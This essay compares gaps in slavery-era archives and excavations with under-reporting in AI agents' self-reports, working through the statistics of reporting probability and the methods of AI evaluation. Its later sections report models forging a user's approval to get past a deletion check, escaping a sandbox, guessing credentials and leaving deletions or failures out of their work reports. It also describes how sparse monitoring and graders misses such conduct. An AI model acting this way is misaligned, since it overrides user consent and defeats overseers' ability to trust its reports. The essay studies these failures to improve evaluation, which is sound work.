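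These figures alone could mislead someone into concluding that the residents had become much richer. The later pits also contained musket balls, gunflints and uniform buttons, including one of a type worn by British troops who landed nearby in April 1781. The plantation's owner later asked the American government to pay for war damage. Samford concludes that soldiers probably threw these things away while staying in the house, or that workmen dumped them when a new owner cleaned up the mansion. Enslaved people almost certainly dug the pits, but we can learn very little from the porcelain about how they lived.

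Some houses leave too few traces for excavators to count them. The southern part of Site 7 had what DAACS calls "an unknown number of slaves' dwellings", none of which has a known subfloor pit. The number of houses is also uncertain at Site 30, another settlement of field workers at Monticello. Neiman (2022), in *Site 30 Updates*, reports that nails were concentrated in two places, which could mean two houses. Pottery was concentrated near the nails and also much further south, where there were hardly any nails, and he could not tell whether the southern pottery marked a third house. Excavators later found a subfloor pit more than 50 feet north of the densest nails and pottery, according to Monticello Magazine (2023), so the house above the pit was probably not the only one. Like Site 8, Site 30 does not appear in the historical documents.

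Finally, the choice of where to dig may have nothing to do with history. During recent building work at Monticello, archaeologists spent five years trying to excavate ahead of the bulldozers. Neiman says the designers of the heating system effectively decided where they dug. They made good discoveries, including the remains of a stove that the enslaved chef James Hemings probably used. But a museum puts new pipes where its visitors and buildings are, so this digging again favours the mansion over the fields. The grid survey has mostly covered Monticello mountain, and the outlying farms are still largely unexplored.

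### Should archaeologists start from the planter's papers?

On Mulberry Row, Kelso used the map among Jefferson's papers to decide where to look, then made sense of what he found by searching for it in the letters, drawings and memoranda. From the 1960s, the New Archaeology movement challenged this approach. Its followers wanted to use physical evidence to explain how societies worked and changed, rather than to illustrate a story already known from documents. The movement had only a limited influence on Kelso, but the later survey, with its grid and random squares, is much closer to its approach.

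Documents are a good place to start because they save a lot of digging and can identify who lived in a house. Jefferson's 1809 survey identified the home of Elizabeth Hemings, which gave archaeologists a rare chance to study what one known enslaved woman had left behind. They cannot learn the names of Site 8's residents from its pottery. Documents can also correct excavators' mistakes. In 1937 the architect Milton Grigg dug in Monticello's North Wing to find out how Jefferson had divided it. The partitions had been wooden, and Grigg did not recognise their rotted traces, so he copied the stables at another plantation. As he was finishing the restoration, a professor found a letter from Jefferson showing that the space had held carriages.

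The papers can also be wrong or misleading. Jefferson drew several plans for his orchard, and some of what he wrote down was never carried out. Excavators can check by looking for the darker soil where someone planted a tree. The more serious objection is that starting with the papers affects which people archaeologists find. If they use an owner's map to decide where to dig, they will learn more about people the owner already recorded, and may then be impressed by how well the documents and the finds agree.

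Agreement between the two kinds of evidence is most informative when they are unlikely to both be wrong. If each were wrong one time in five, for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong only one time in 25. If the same cause made both wrong, they would be wrong together one time in five, and the second would add nothing to the first.

Jefferson's notes and the excavated objects give fairly independent support for placing the overseer's house on Site 7, since a mistake in his notes would not have affected what was buried there. Jefferson wrote that the house was half a mile from his own, which matches the site's actual distance. The pottery and other goods found there were costlier than those at other slave dwellings of the period, which fits an overseer living there. The objects also suggest that people left in about 1805, and in 1809 Jefferson referred to "the former overseer's house".

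There are no documents about the residents of Site 6, which field workers occupied in the early 1800s. It had two houses about 100 feet apart. The northern household used fashionable decorated pottery called pearlware, while the southern one mostly had plain creamware. Monticello (2018) considers whether the northern house was newer, since pearlware became popular later, or its residents were better off. A newer house should have had a larger share of machine-made nails, but the difference was negligible. The northern house also had more metal buttons and much more window glass, which favours the explanation that its residents were better off.

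The rubbish suggests why. People who expect to stay somewhere tend to move large pieces of rubbish away from the house and leave the small ones, while people who expect to move on don't bother. Archaeologists have seen this pattern in small communities around the world. At Site 6, rubbish was sorted this way around the northern house but not the southern one. A household that expected to be there next year had reason to put work into a garden. Accounts kept by Jefferson's granddaughters show that enslaved people earned money by selling garden produce.

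This plausibly explains an inequality among field workers that nobody had expected. But the nails, buttons, glass and rubbish all came from the same ground, so a plough or a badly placed trench could have distorted the evidence from several of them at once. Neither could have affected the granddaughters' accounts, but the granddaughters did not say who lived in the northern house.

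## How does silence distort an estimate, and when is it evidence?

The crew at Monticello chose the spacing of its test pits, so anyone can estimate how often the survey would miss a scatter of a given size and density. Someone who counts behaviours in an AI agent's reports usually can't make a similar estimate, because the count depends as much on what the agent chose to mention as on what it did.

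Let *p* be the true rate of a behaviour, meaning the share of sessions in which it occurs, and let *q* be its reporting probability. If the agent never reports something that didn't happen, the reported rate *r* is

*r* = *p* × *q*

Suppose an agent works through 1,000 sessions, and two behaviours, A and B, each occur in 100 of them. A might be skipping a slow test, and B might be deleting a file that the user wanted to keep. These figures are invented:

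| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which it occurs | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting probability | 60% | 5% |
| Reports that mention it | 60 | 5 |
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Reported rate | 6% | 0.5% |

Going by the reports, A looks twelve times as common as B.

Running more sessions doesn't correct this bias. With 5 mentions in 1,000 sessions, a standard 95% confidence interval for B's reported rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. With 50 mentions in 10,000 sessions, it runs from about 0.4% to 0.7%. The second interval is narrower, but both are far below the true rate of 10%. Official statisticians have the same problem with large datasets collected without a known sampling plan, such as opt-in online surveys. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) points out that chance variation matters less in these datasets and selection bias matters more.

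Silence can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model does B in only 5% of sessions but reports it in 20% of those sessions. Its reported rate is 1%. Because it is more candid, it looks twice as bad as the first model when it is really half as bad. A comparison of reported rates is reliable only if both models have about the same probability of reporting B, though that probability can be very low.

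Ignoring false reports can also distort the estimate, even when they are rare. If the agent reports B in a share *f* of the sessions where B did not occur, the reported rate becomes *pq* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Even if *f* is only 0.5%, the 900 sessions without B will produce four or five false mentions, nearly as many as the five true ones. The same *f* would hardly affect the figure for A.

### Can the reports reveal their own reporting probability?

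A reader can't infer B's true rate of 10% from its reported rate of 0.5% alone. The agent might do B in 0.5% of sessions and always report it, or do it in half of all sessions and report it one time in a hundred. If there are no false reports, the reports establish only that the true rate is at least 0.5%.

Cities have this difficulty when they rely on residents to report local problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that the reporting rate cannot be determined from the number of reported incidents alone. In the simplest case, incidents occur at random at a steady average rate, and each has the same probability of being reported. The number of reported incidents then follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, whose only parameter is the incident rate multiplied by that probability. A district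 with 100 incidents a month, a tenth of them reported, therefore produces the same distribution of counts as a district with 10 incidents a month, all reported, and collecting more counts would not distinguish the two.

Counts of an infectious disease have more structure, because this week's cases cause some of next week's. But *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) reaches much the same conclusion, that it is generally not feasible to estimate the reporting probability from the series of cases without first fixing the value of one of the model's other parameters. An analyst who wrongly assumes full reporting will end up describing a different epidemic with the same averages, variances and correlations over time as the reported cases, and so couldn't detect the mistake from those figures.

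### Data missing not at random

Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes data to go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains that in Rubin's theory every data point has some likelihood of being missing, and the three categories in its title differ in what that likelihood depends on.

Data are missing completely at random if every case is equally likely to be missing. If a faulty disk destroys one report in ten regardless of content, the surviving reports still give the same rates, with slightly less precision.

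Data are called, somewhat confusingly, "missing at random" if the probability that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst has observed. Suppose an agent reports B every time it does B. It does B in 5% of 800 short sessions and 30% of 200 long ones, which makes 100 cases, but a disk fault destroys a random half of the reports from long sessions. The surviving reports show 70 cases in 900 sessions, or 7.8%. Because the evaluator knows how many sessions were long, they can calculate the rates for short and long sessions separately and weight them by the original number of sessions of each kind, which brings the estimate back to 10%.

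Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing still depends on the value itself after the analyst accounts for everything observed. Infants missing from Caribbean plantation books are an example, since many were left out because they had died. An agent that leaves out deletions because they are deletions creates the same kind of gap, and adjusting for session length won't correct it.

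Missing answers are also harder to detect in reports than in most surveys. When someone skips a survey question, they leave a blank that the analyst can count. A report that omits B may look exactly like one from a session in which B never happened. In the example, 995 reports don't mention B, but B occurred in 95 of those sessions. An evaluator who records every silent report as a "no" therefore makes 95 mistakes.

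### When the inclusion probability is zero

If the evaluator knew the reporting probabilities, they could correct the estimate with a method that statisticians still use, from Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). The method weights each sampled case by one divided by its inclusion probability. The first random squares on Site 8 covered a sixteenth of the ground, so each piece of pottery from them counts as sixteen. In the same way, each report of B would count as twenty cases and each report of A as one and two-thirds, and both totals would come to 100.

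The method works because a case with inclusion probability *q* has a chance *q* of adding 1/*q* to the total, so on average it adds exactly one. The estimate is noisy when *q* is small. For example, one more or one fewer report of B changes it by 20.

But the inclusion probabilities have to be known and non-zero, as de Waal and Scholtus note. Suppose the agent also does C in 100 sessions and never mentions it. C's weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined, and there are no reports of C to weight anyway. The weighted total for all three behaviours will therefore be about 200 instead of 300, and running more sessions won't correct the undercount.

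*Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2023) draws a related distinction between stochastic and deterministic undercoverage. In the stochastic case, everyone in the population had some chance of taking part, and existing methods can deal with the gaps. In the deterministic case, some people had no chance, which violates an assumption of those methods.

An evaluator may not be able to tell which case applies. If an agent does something in 100 of 1,000 sessions and mentions it once in every thousand occurrences, there is about a 90% chance that none of the reports will mention it. In 100,000 sessions at the same rates, about ten reports would mention it, while C would still have none. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 sessions would probably see zero for both.

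If 1,000 sessions contain no mentions of a behavior, the reported rate is probably below 0.3%, because at 0.3% there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. The limit on the true rate depends on *q*, the share of occurrences that the agent mentions. If *q* is 5%, the true rate is probably below 6%, but if *q* is 0.3% or less, the behavior could be occurring in every session.

A zero inclusion probability is specific to one method of collecting evidence. Reweighting Jefferson's papers would not have revealed Site 8, but digging a grid of holes did.

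### The argument from silence

To argue from silence is to infer, from a source's failure to mention something, that it didn't happen. The philosopher Elliott Sober showed that if finding some piece of evidence would support a hypothesis, then looking for it and not finding it must count against the hypothesis at least a little. Strevens (2008) calls this the "risk principle" in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober's argument. It implies that the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which seems to rule out arguments from silence, is wrong if taken literally.

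How much it counts is a matter for Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that B occurred in a particular session, then reads a report that doesn't mention it. Without false reports, a session without B always produces silence about B, so the new probability is

0.1 × (1 − *q*) / [0.1 × (1 − *q*) + 0.9]

The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of 1,000 sessions:

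| Evidence | Sessions that produce it | Of these, sessions where the behaviour occurred | Probability that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that doesn't mention B | 995 | 95 | 9.5% |
| A report that doesn't mention A | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| A denial of B, if a specific question brings an admission 90% of the time | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |

Silence about B is almost no evidence, since it barely moves the evaluator's estimate from the initial 10%. Silence about A is some evidence. The denial is much stronger evidence, but only because we assume that the agent would usually have made an admission when asked. If the agent answered "no" to every such question, its denials would leave the probability at 10%.

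If the agent also falsely admitted to B in 10% of the sessions without it, a denial would still lower the probability of B to about 1.2%. But there would be 90 false admissions alongside 90 true ones, so an admission would be correct only half the time.

### What makes a mention likely?

The philosopher Timothy McGrew breaks the chance that historians would have a mention of an event into three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event, that an author who noticed it would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived and reached modern historians. Multiplying the three gives an approximate chance of a mention if the event had happened. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies this breakdown to early Christian history.

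The product of the three probabilities is often lower than people expect. If all three are 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If all three are 0.67, silence raises it to only about 59%. So a historian can think each step is more likely than not and still have a very weak argument.

Milstead's main example is a six-step argument about Papias, a second-century bishop. In the 1870s, Walter Cassels argued that Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because otherwise the later church historian Eusebius, who had access to many early Christian books that are now lost, would have mentioned it. The argument assumes that if Papias had known these Gospels, he would have noticed their standing and written about it, and his writing would have survived for Eusebius. It also assumes that Eusebius would have noticed what Papias wrote and mentioned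 it in a work that survived for modern readers. With a probability of 0.95 at every step, the argument is about as strong as the three-step one with 0.9. With 0.6 at every step, it has almost no force.

An agent that delegates work creates a similar chain. If a subagent deletes a file, it has to notice the deletion and report it, and the report has to reach the main agent. The main agent then has to pick out the deletion and mention it in a message, and the user has to see that message. If each of these six steps has a 90% chance of success, the user would hear about only 53% of deletions.

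Archaeologists can sometimes make a much stronger argument from silence, because people who live somewhere for a generation leave a great deal behind. In the early 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell, a mound that scholars generally identified as the biblical city of Ai. She found remains from earlier and later periods but essentially none from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many scholars concluded that the capture of the city described in the Bible hadn't happened. A larger excavation thirty years later produced the same result. Archaeologists judged the few possible Bronze Age sherds to be strays, much as an evaluator might discount one or two false reports.

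The survey at Monticello shows how much the meaning of an empty test pit depends on what people owned. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a patch of ground once held a house, and four test pits there come up empty. The probability of a house falls to about 4% if its residents would have left one object per square foot, but only to about 42% if they would have left a tenth as many.

Silence can also be evidence that a behaviour occurred. When someone doesn't deny an unflattering claim, people often take it as a sign that the claim is true, as Madsen and Yousefi, psychologists at the London School of Economics, discuss in a 2023 conference paper. They suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between a source's motives. An agent's silence could be evidence even without any motive behind it. Suppose an agent mentions the test results in 95% of sessions where the tests pass and 30% of sessions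 where they fail, and that they fail in 10% of sessions. If the agent doesn't mention the tests, the chance that they failed is about 61%.

Silence is therefore informative only if its likelihood differs noticeably depending on whether the behaviour occurred. It is reassuring only if the model would probably have mentioned the behaviour, which requires that the model knew about it and had both room and reason to include it. Several silent reports are stronger evidence than one only if their silence doesn't share a cause. If a report template has no space for deleted files, every report will omit deletions, so a hundred such reports are no more informative about deletions than one.

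### What if the reporting probability is a guess?

All of these calculations need a value for *q*, and one can fairly object that people usually make it up. Strevens makes a similar objection using fossils. Everyone can agree that finding a fossil of an intermediate species shows the species existed, and that finding none counts slightly against its existence. But how much the failure counts depends on how likely such animals were to fossilise and how likely the expedition was to find them, and scientists may reasonably disagree about both. Strevens calls agreement on the direction of the evidence worthless without some agreement on its strength, because nobody can tell whether the species never existed or the search was too short.

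That seems too strong for an evaluator who has to make a decision. Milstead suggests trying the highest and lowest values of *q* that anyone could reasonably defend. If *q* is between 5% and 60%, silence lowers a 10% probability to between 9.5% and 4.3%. If the evaluator would investigate anything above 2%, the disagreement about *q* doesn't change the decision.

The philosopher John Lange, whom Milstead quotes, argued that a historical event may be the only one of its kind, so historians may have no way to find out how often a writer would have reported it. Evaluators, by contrast, can run the same task many times and compare the model's reports with the logs. But they can measure *q* only for behaviours they have thought to look for, and a model that reliably reports skipped tests may not report deleted files as reliably.

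Doubt about *q* also limits how much a long run of silence can show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a disposition to do B in 10% of sessions, and that without this disposition it never does B. If *q* is known to be 5%, 1,000 reports that don't mention B would lower that chance to about 0.7%. But if there is a 20% chance that a model with the disposition never reports B, and *q* is otherwise 5%, the same reports would lower it only to about 17%, and another million would barely change it. If the logs always show B when it happens, fifty randomly chosen logs without it would lower the chance from 50% to about 0.5%.

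## Which AI evaluations resemble an archive, and where does the likeness end?

An evaluation resembles an archive to the extent that its record depends on what the model volunteers. Some evaluations use only the model's own account, others hardly use it, and developers usually combine several kinds.

Many of them appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and how it was tested. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2, and the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that its card keeps the main methods. The table orders the methods from most to least dependent on the model's account.

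| Method | What the evaluator goes by | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on values or personality | The model's description of itself | How the model describes itself | What the model does |
| Welfare or retirement interview | Answers, with follow-up questions | Stated preferences and objections | Anything training has taught the model to leave out |
| Grader that credits stated success | The closing message | Whether the agent reported success | Whether the work succeeded |
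| Count of remarks about being tested | Written reasoning | How often the model mentions a test | Awareness the model doesn't write down |
| Choice between tasks | The model's choices | Which listed tasks it prefers | Tasks nobody listed |
| Behavioural test | Conduct in a set situation | A rate for that situation | Other situations |
| Log review | Tool calls and their results | What happened in logged sessions | Unlogged work, and often the reason for an action |

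### Asking the model

A questionnaire might ask a model how strongly it agrees that it stays honest under pressure. The answers are easy to collect, but Blandfort and Pawar, in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), found that a model's description of its own conduct poorly predicts what it does.

Interviews allow follow-up questions. For its welfare assessment, Anthropic had another Claude model interview Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, including consciousness, control and retirement. It ran about 25 interviews for each of 41 starting questions. On questions about possibly unpleasant circumstances, Mythos 5.1 gave an average rating of 4.41 out of 7, where 4 is neutral. Anthropic also told some interviewers to push for positive answers and others to push for negative ones, and the average ratings differed by only 0.69 points. Historians of the Federal Writers' Project had to work out the interviewer's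 influence decades later, from a non-randomised sample.

Stable answers can still be wrong. In 93.9% of responses, Mythos 5.1 noted that it might be answering positively only because of its training. If that is true, the same training affected all thousand or so interviews, so holding more would not help. Anthropic doubts that the remark comes from advanced self-awareness and suggests that the model may have picked it up from training text on the subject. (When Anthropic asked three copies of the model to comment on a draft, all three objected to this passage.)

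Other evidence doesn't always match the interviews. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 gave its circumstances some of the highest ratings of any model the company had evaluated, but expressed a neutral to mildly positive mood in training and ordinary use. The answers also depend on what information the model is given. Opus 5 put the chance that it was a moral patient, meaning something whose interests matter for their own sake, at 41%. With access to internal documents and a draft system card, it gave figures between 15% and 35%. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, calls this "stacking the deck". The model could also have given lower figures because it was better informed, and the figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

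Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, assessed Claude Mythos Preview mainly through interviews. It found the model significantly less suggestible on welfare topics than the older Opus 4, according to the summary *Eleos AI Research*. The model readily talked as though it had experiences, but routinely qualified what it said. In 2025 Anthropic and Eleos had used both interviews and behavioural experiments on Claude 4. NYU (2025), announcing a discussion of the results, noted that both organisations had warned against taking them at face value. When and why a model's stated preferences differ from its choices is still an open question, which Eleos's chief scientist offers as a project for new researchers in MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*.

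Interviews with models about to be retired are also a poor way to find out what those models did, because by default a model has no memory of its conversations with millions of users. The interviews can record what a model says it wants, but a model invited to reminisce tends to do so even without those memories. In one interview, Mythos 5.1 described Anthropic's commitments as "weights kept, models asked before retirement, a standing invitation back" (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). But it dismissed much of what older models say in an internal environment where Anthropic keeps them running, calling it "fluent stories about lives they never had".

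### Grading the report or the work

Some graders that are supposed to measure performance still depend on the model's account of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites earlier work in which language-model judges relied on cues such as confident closing language. The paper also describes Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. Some graders are harder to fool. In a different test, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

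Even a measure based on reasoning that looks private can depend on what the model volunteers. Anthropic counts how often its models write that someone may be grading them. In one long simulated conversation about emotional support, the model had not mentioned a grader, but a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words produced phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". The translations may be wrong. Anthropic used the tool on conversations it had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so the results don't show how often this happens.

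A model doesn't have to describe itself accurately to choose between tasks, so this kind of test is less demanding. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 pairs of realistic tasks from a set of 3,640 and ranked the tasks by how often the model chose them. Covert sabotage, harassment and misinformation ranked near the bottom. This is good evidence about what the model picks when it is given options, but agents are rarely given options in their actual work.

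Logs are most useful when evaluators can use them to disprove what a model says. During internal use of Fable 5.1, a check required the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation. The model got past it by attributing to the user the words "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. The user did send an approval message, but in different words. Someone who read only the model's request would have had no reason to doubt the quotation.

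### Where an evaluation loses information

Trouillot's four moments correspond roughly to what a developer logs, what it keeps, what it looks for and what it publishes.

Evaluators can't use a log to correct a report if nobody kept the log. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator discusses an agent that deleted jobs in an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic had not logged. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announces that it has expanded its monitoring to most other internal work by agents using its most advanced models. That should help, but some work remains unmonitored, and anyone estimating a rate would need to know whether that work is unusual.

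Developers also delete records, often because customers want them to. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 30 days as the default period for keeping data from Fable models for safety monitoring, and some customers can arrange for no retention. An evaluator who thinks of a new question after the records are deleted can't use them to answer it.

Records of past trials can be very useful. One of Anthropic's partners was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw to read files outside the sandbox. The partner then searched further and found that the older Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test. As with the facts about Sans Souci in the printed histories, nobody had noticed the earlier behaviour until they knew what to search for.

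An evaluator may also read very little of what a developer keeps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all happened on a part of its systems where monitoring sampled 0.2% of the activity. If the sample was random and each incident took up one session, each incident had a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. Monitoring would have an even chance of catching at least one incident only if there were about 350 of them.

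The measured rate also depends on how evaluators define an unfaithful report. Anthropic checked training sessions for closing reports that contradicted what the model had done, and flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's sessions in a set of environments that older models had also used. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real coding sessions, a rate about two hundred times as high. Much of the difference is probably due to Anthropic flagging only clear-cut contradictions, while the paper also counted claims that went beyond the evidence. The models and tasks differed too. Both evaluations compared reports with records of the work, so this gap has little to do with what the models volunteered.

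Developers then choose what to publish. Anthropic gave another model, Mythos 5, access to internal discussions and asked whether a draft of the alignment section left out anything important. Mythos 5 reported that the draft was accurate but raised reservations about its "selection". For example, Anthropic staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from third parties to describe those two and considered neither as concerning as the incident it had reported.

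Mythos 5 also identified a behavioural test result that Anthropic had omitted because it was within the range of random variation. Omitting it is reasonable for a single card. But if a small problem appeared in five models in a row and each card left it out for the same reason, a reader could not combine the results.

Outside reviewers don't necessarily solve this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* partly on a non-public supplement from Anthropic, so the public can't retrace all of its reasoning. Published summaries of outside reviews can also be out of date. After releasing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its summary of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

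### What a behavioural test leaves out

Behavioural tests depend on what their designers thought to include, though not on what a model volunteers. Blandfort and Pawar point out that such tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may encounter. Anthropic hand-wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios for its main behavioural audit and lists seven possible blind spots, including very long tasks, work with other agents and conversations in languages other than English.

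While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff read transcripts and noticed that some computer tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. Guessing one could earn a reward. They built a new test around such screens, and every Claude model they had released tried to find or guess credentials in every run. Tests without login screens would have recorded no such attempts.

Another of Anthropic's measurements shows the same effect. An automated check for misuse of credentials never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older training environments, but it flagged 0.43% of sessions across the full set, which included newer environments. The model and the check were the same, so the difference comes from which environments Anthropic examined. Similarly, an archaeologist who dug only along Mulberry Row might conclude that nobody lived in the fields.

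Unlike archaeologists, who can only dig where people once lived, evaluators can invent a situation that has never occurred and see what a model does. But they still have to think of the situation, and they have no equivalent of a 40-foot grid that covers everything a user might ask.

### Running the model again

In Anthropic's behavioural audit, an investigator model plays the user and can rewind a conversation or start again with different instructions, whereas a historian cannot restart Susan Hamlin's interview with a different interviewer. Researchers can also change one feature at a time, which is the best way to find out whether that feature causes an omission.

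Repetition works best for common behaviour. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions on its 2,100 scenarios, or roughly two for each. If a model does something in one run out of ten, the behaviour will appear in neither of two independent runs 81% of the time. The real chance of seeing it is higher because a session can contain dozens of conversations, but some behaviours are much rarer than one in ten. Anthropic concedes that no feasible number of sessions could characterise the rarest ones well.

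The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Archaeologists don't have this problem, because buried pottery doesn't change when someone looks for it.

Running a model again does not recover a lost session. The paused copies that Xu and colleagues questioned could answer well because they still had the text of the work. A fresh copy without that text cannot reliably report what an earlier copy did. An evaluator can learn about the model's disposition by watching the fresh copy attempt a similar task, but a user who wants to know what happened to a particular file still needs the log.

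### Power, format and training

The silences in the archive of slavery resulted largely from who held power, and the people left out had lives that continued whether or not anyone recorded them.

An agent's omissions can have much more mundane causes. Its message may have been too short, or its training may have rewarded reports that sounded finished. Developers can test these explanations by changing the format or the training and measuring the reports again.

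The agent keeps the record itself, so it is more like an overseer who chose what to enter in a plantation book than like the people of Site 8. The missing information is about an event, such as the deletion of a file.

Welfare interviews more closely resemble those of the Federal Writers' Project. During training, an early version of Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic that it would hedge criticism of the company more than it otherwise would, because "the audience is also the trainer". Hamlin thought her interviewer, Jessie Butler, came from the Welfare office. In both cases the interviewer had, or seemed to have, power over the one answering. But Hamlin had good reasons to be guarded, and nobody knows whether a model has anything comparable to lose or to hide. Anthropic describes itself as "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally, and the model may have learned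 to write the remark about the trainer.

Power does affect these evaluations in a more ordinary way, because the same company trains the model, interviews it and decides which answers to publish. In Anthropic's longest interviews, for example, Mythos 5.1 sometimes gave non-public information, which the company left out of the card. Anthropic describes these omissions as minor, but readers can't check this.

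### Does the comparison demean enslaved people?

Readers may fairly object to any comparison between enslaved people and computer programs. Slaveholders treated people as property and listed them in the same accounts as tools and livestock, so comparing them to a commercial product can repeat the insult. It can also reduce their suffering to an illustration for software testers. Calling a model "silenced" also suggests that its developer has done it a similar wrong, and there is no good evidence of that.

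Limiting the comparison to sampling avoids some of this. The claim is then only that people who rely on one kind of record will miss whatever its producer was unlikely to include. It is about account books and agents' reports, and it doesn't require enslaved people and AI models to have anything in common. It also has no bearing on how much the deaths of unrecorded infants mattered.

Unreported potholes would illustrate sampling bias just as well as the records of slavery do. The best reason to discuss slavery is that its historians and archaeologists have spent decades looking for people whom the documents missed, and have learned a lot about how such searches go wrong. Evaluators can learn from the excavators who dug random squares on Site 8 and from the scholars who compared interviews by the race of the interviewer, which is a reason to study and credit their work. It doesn't excuse mentioning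 slavery only to make a software problem sound more serious, and some readers may reasonably think potholes would be a better example.

The narrow version also offers less. Historians look for the residents of Site 8 partly because those people deserve to be remembered, whereas an evaluator looks for unreported deletions to get a better estimate. Inclusion probabilities don't imply that evaluators have the same duty to models that historians have to the dead. If models turn out to have interests of their own, the evidence will have to come from something other than gaps in their reports.

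## How much of its work does an agent report without being asked?

On average, a coding agent's closing message mentions about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated this from 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used agents on their own projects. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The figure is low in large part because of how they counted, and a good summary has to leave out most actions anyway.

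### Counting actions

Of the 5,851 sessions, 5,115 had both a closing message and a log that could be compared. A language model split each message into separate claims, for example that the agent had edited a file or that the tests passed. If a claim named a file or a command, a program matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A model then tried to match the remaining claims. The omission rate for a session is

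omission rate = 1 − *m* / *n*

where *n* is the number of actions in the log and *m* is the number of those actions that at least one claim matched. The average was 90.6% and the median 94.9%.

Each claim can match at most one action, which raises the omission rate. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Suppose an agent reads 40 files, edits seven and runs twelve commands, then writes a message with four claims, one of which is that it renamed a setting in all seven files. That claim counts for only one edit, so the omission rate is at least 1 − 4/59, or 93%. If the claim counted for all seven edits, the rate could fall to 83%.

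The whole collection had only 20,641 claims. Even if each had matched a different action, together they would have covered less than 6% of the tool calls. (The average of one in eleven is higher because every session counts equally, and a few claims cover more of a short session.)

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. Their omission rate also counts a text search the same as a deletion. They found 1,148 commands, or 0.3% of the total, that looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and its contents. They did not calculate a separate omission rate for these commands, though it would be much more useful to a supervisor than the overall rate.

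In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) looked for more serious gaps by giving small coding jobs to 14 combinations of model and agent software, with 18 runs for each. A program compared each final message with the agent's command log and flagged three problems: claiming that tests passed without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files but then writing almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in five of its 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most of the combinations never did. Serious omissions may therefore be much rarer than the 90.6% suggests. But an agent that does one of these things 15% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not doing it in any of 18 runs. The jobs were also short, so there was less to leave out.

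Omissions from an agent's report are also only a weak sign that its work will need correcting. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's abstract, omission did not depend on whether a person later had to correct the work. Their results do show a small difference, with an omission rate about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

They also compared reports with the plans that agents had stated beforehand. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). This would be worrying, because a supervisor particularly needs to hear about departures from the plan, but part of the pattern is built into the measure. The measure takes the share of the report's sequence of action types that also appears, in order, in the plan, and subtracts the share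 that appears in the log. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, anything its report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the score cannot favour the plan. The measure does not force high scores for agents that abandoned their plans, so there may still be a real effect, but the correlation probably exaggerates it.

### What can a reader reconstruct?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log could be recovered from the closing message alone. They gave a model only that message and asked it to list the actions the message implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list with F1, which here is twice the number of correctly listed actions divided by the number listed plus the number in the log. The average score was 20.2%, which they describe as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log.

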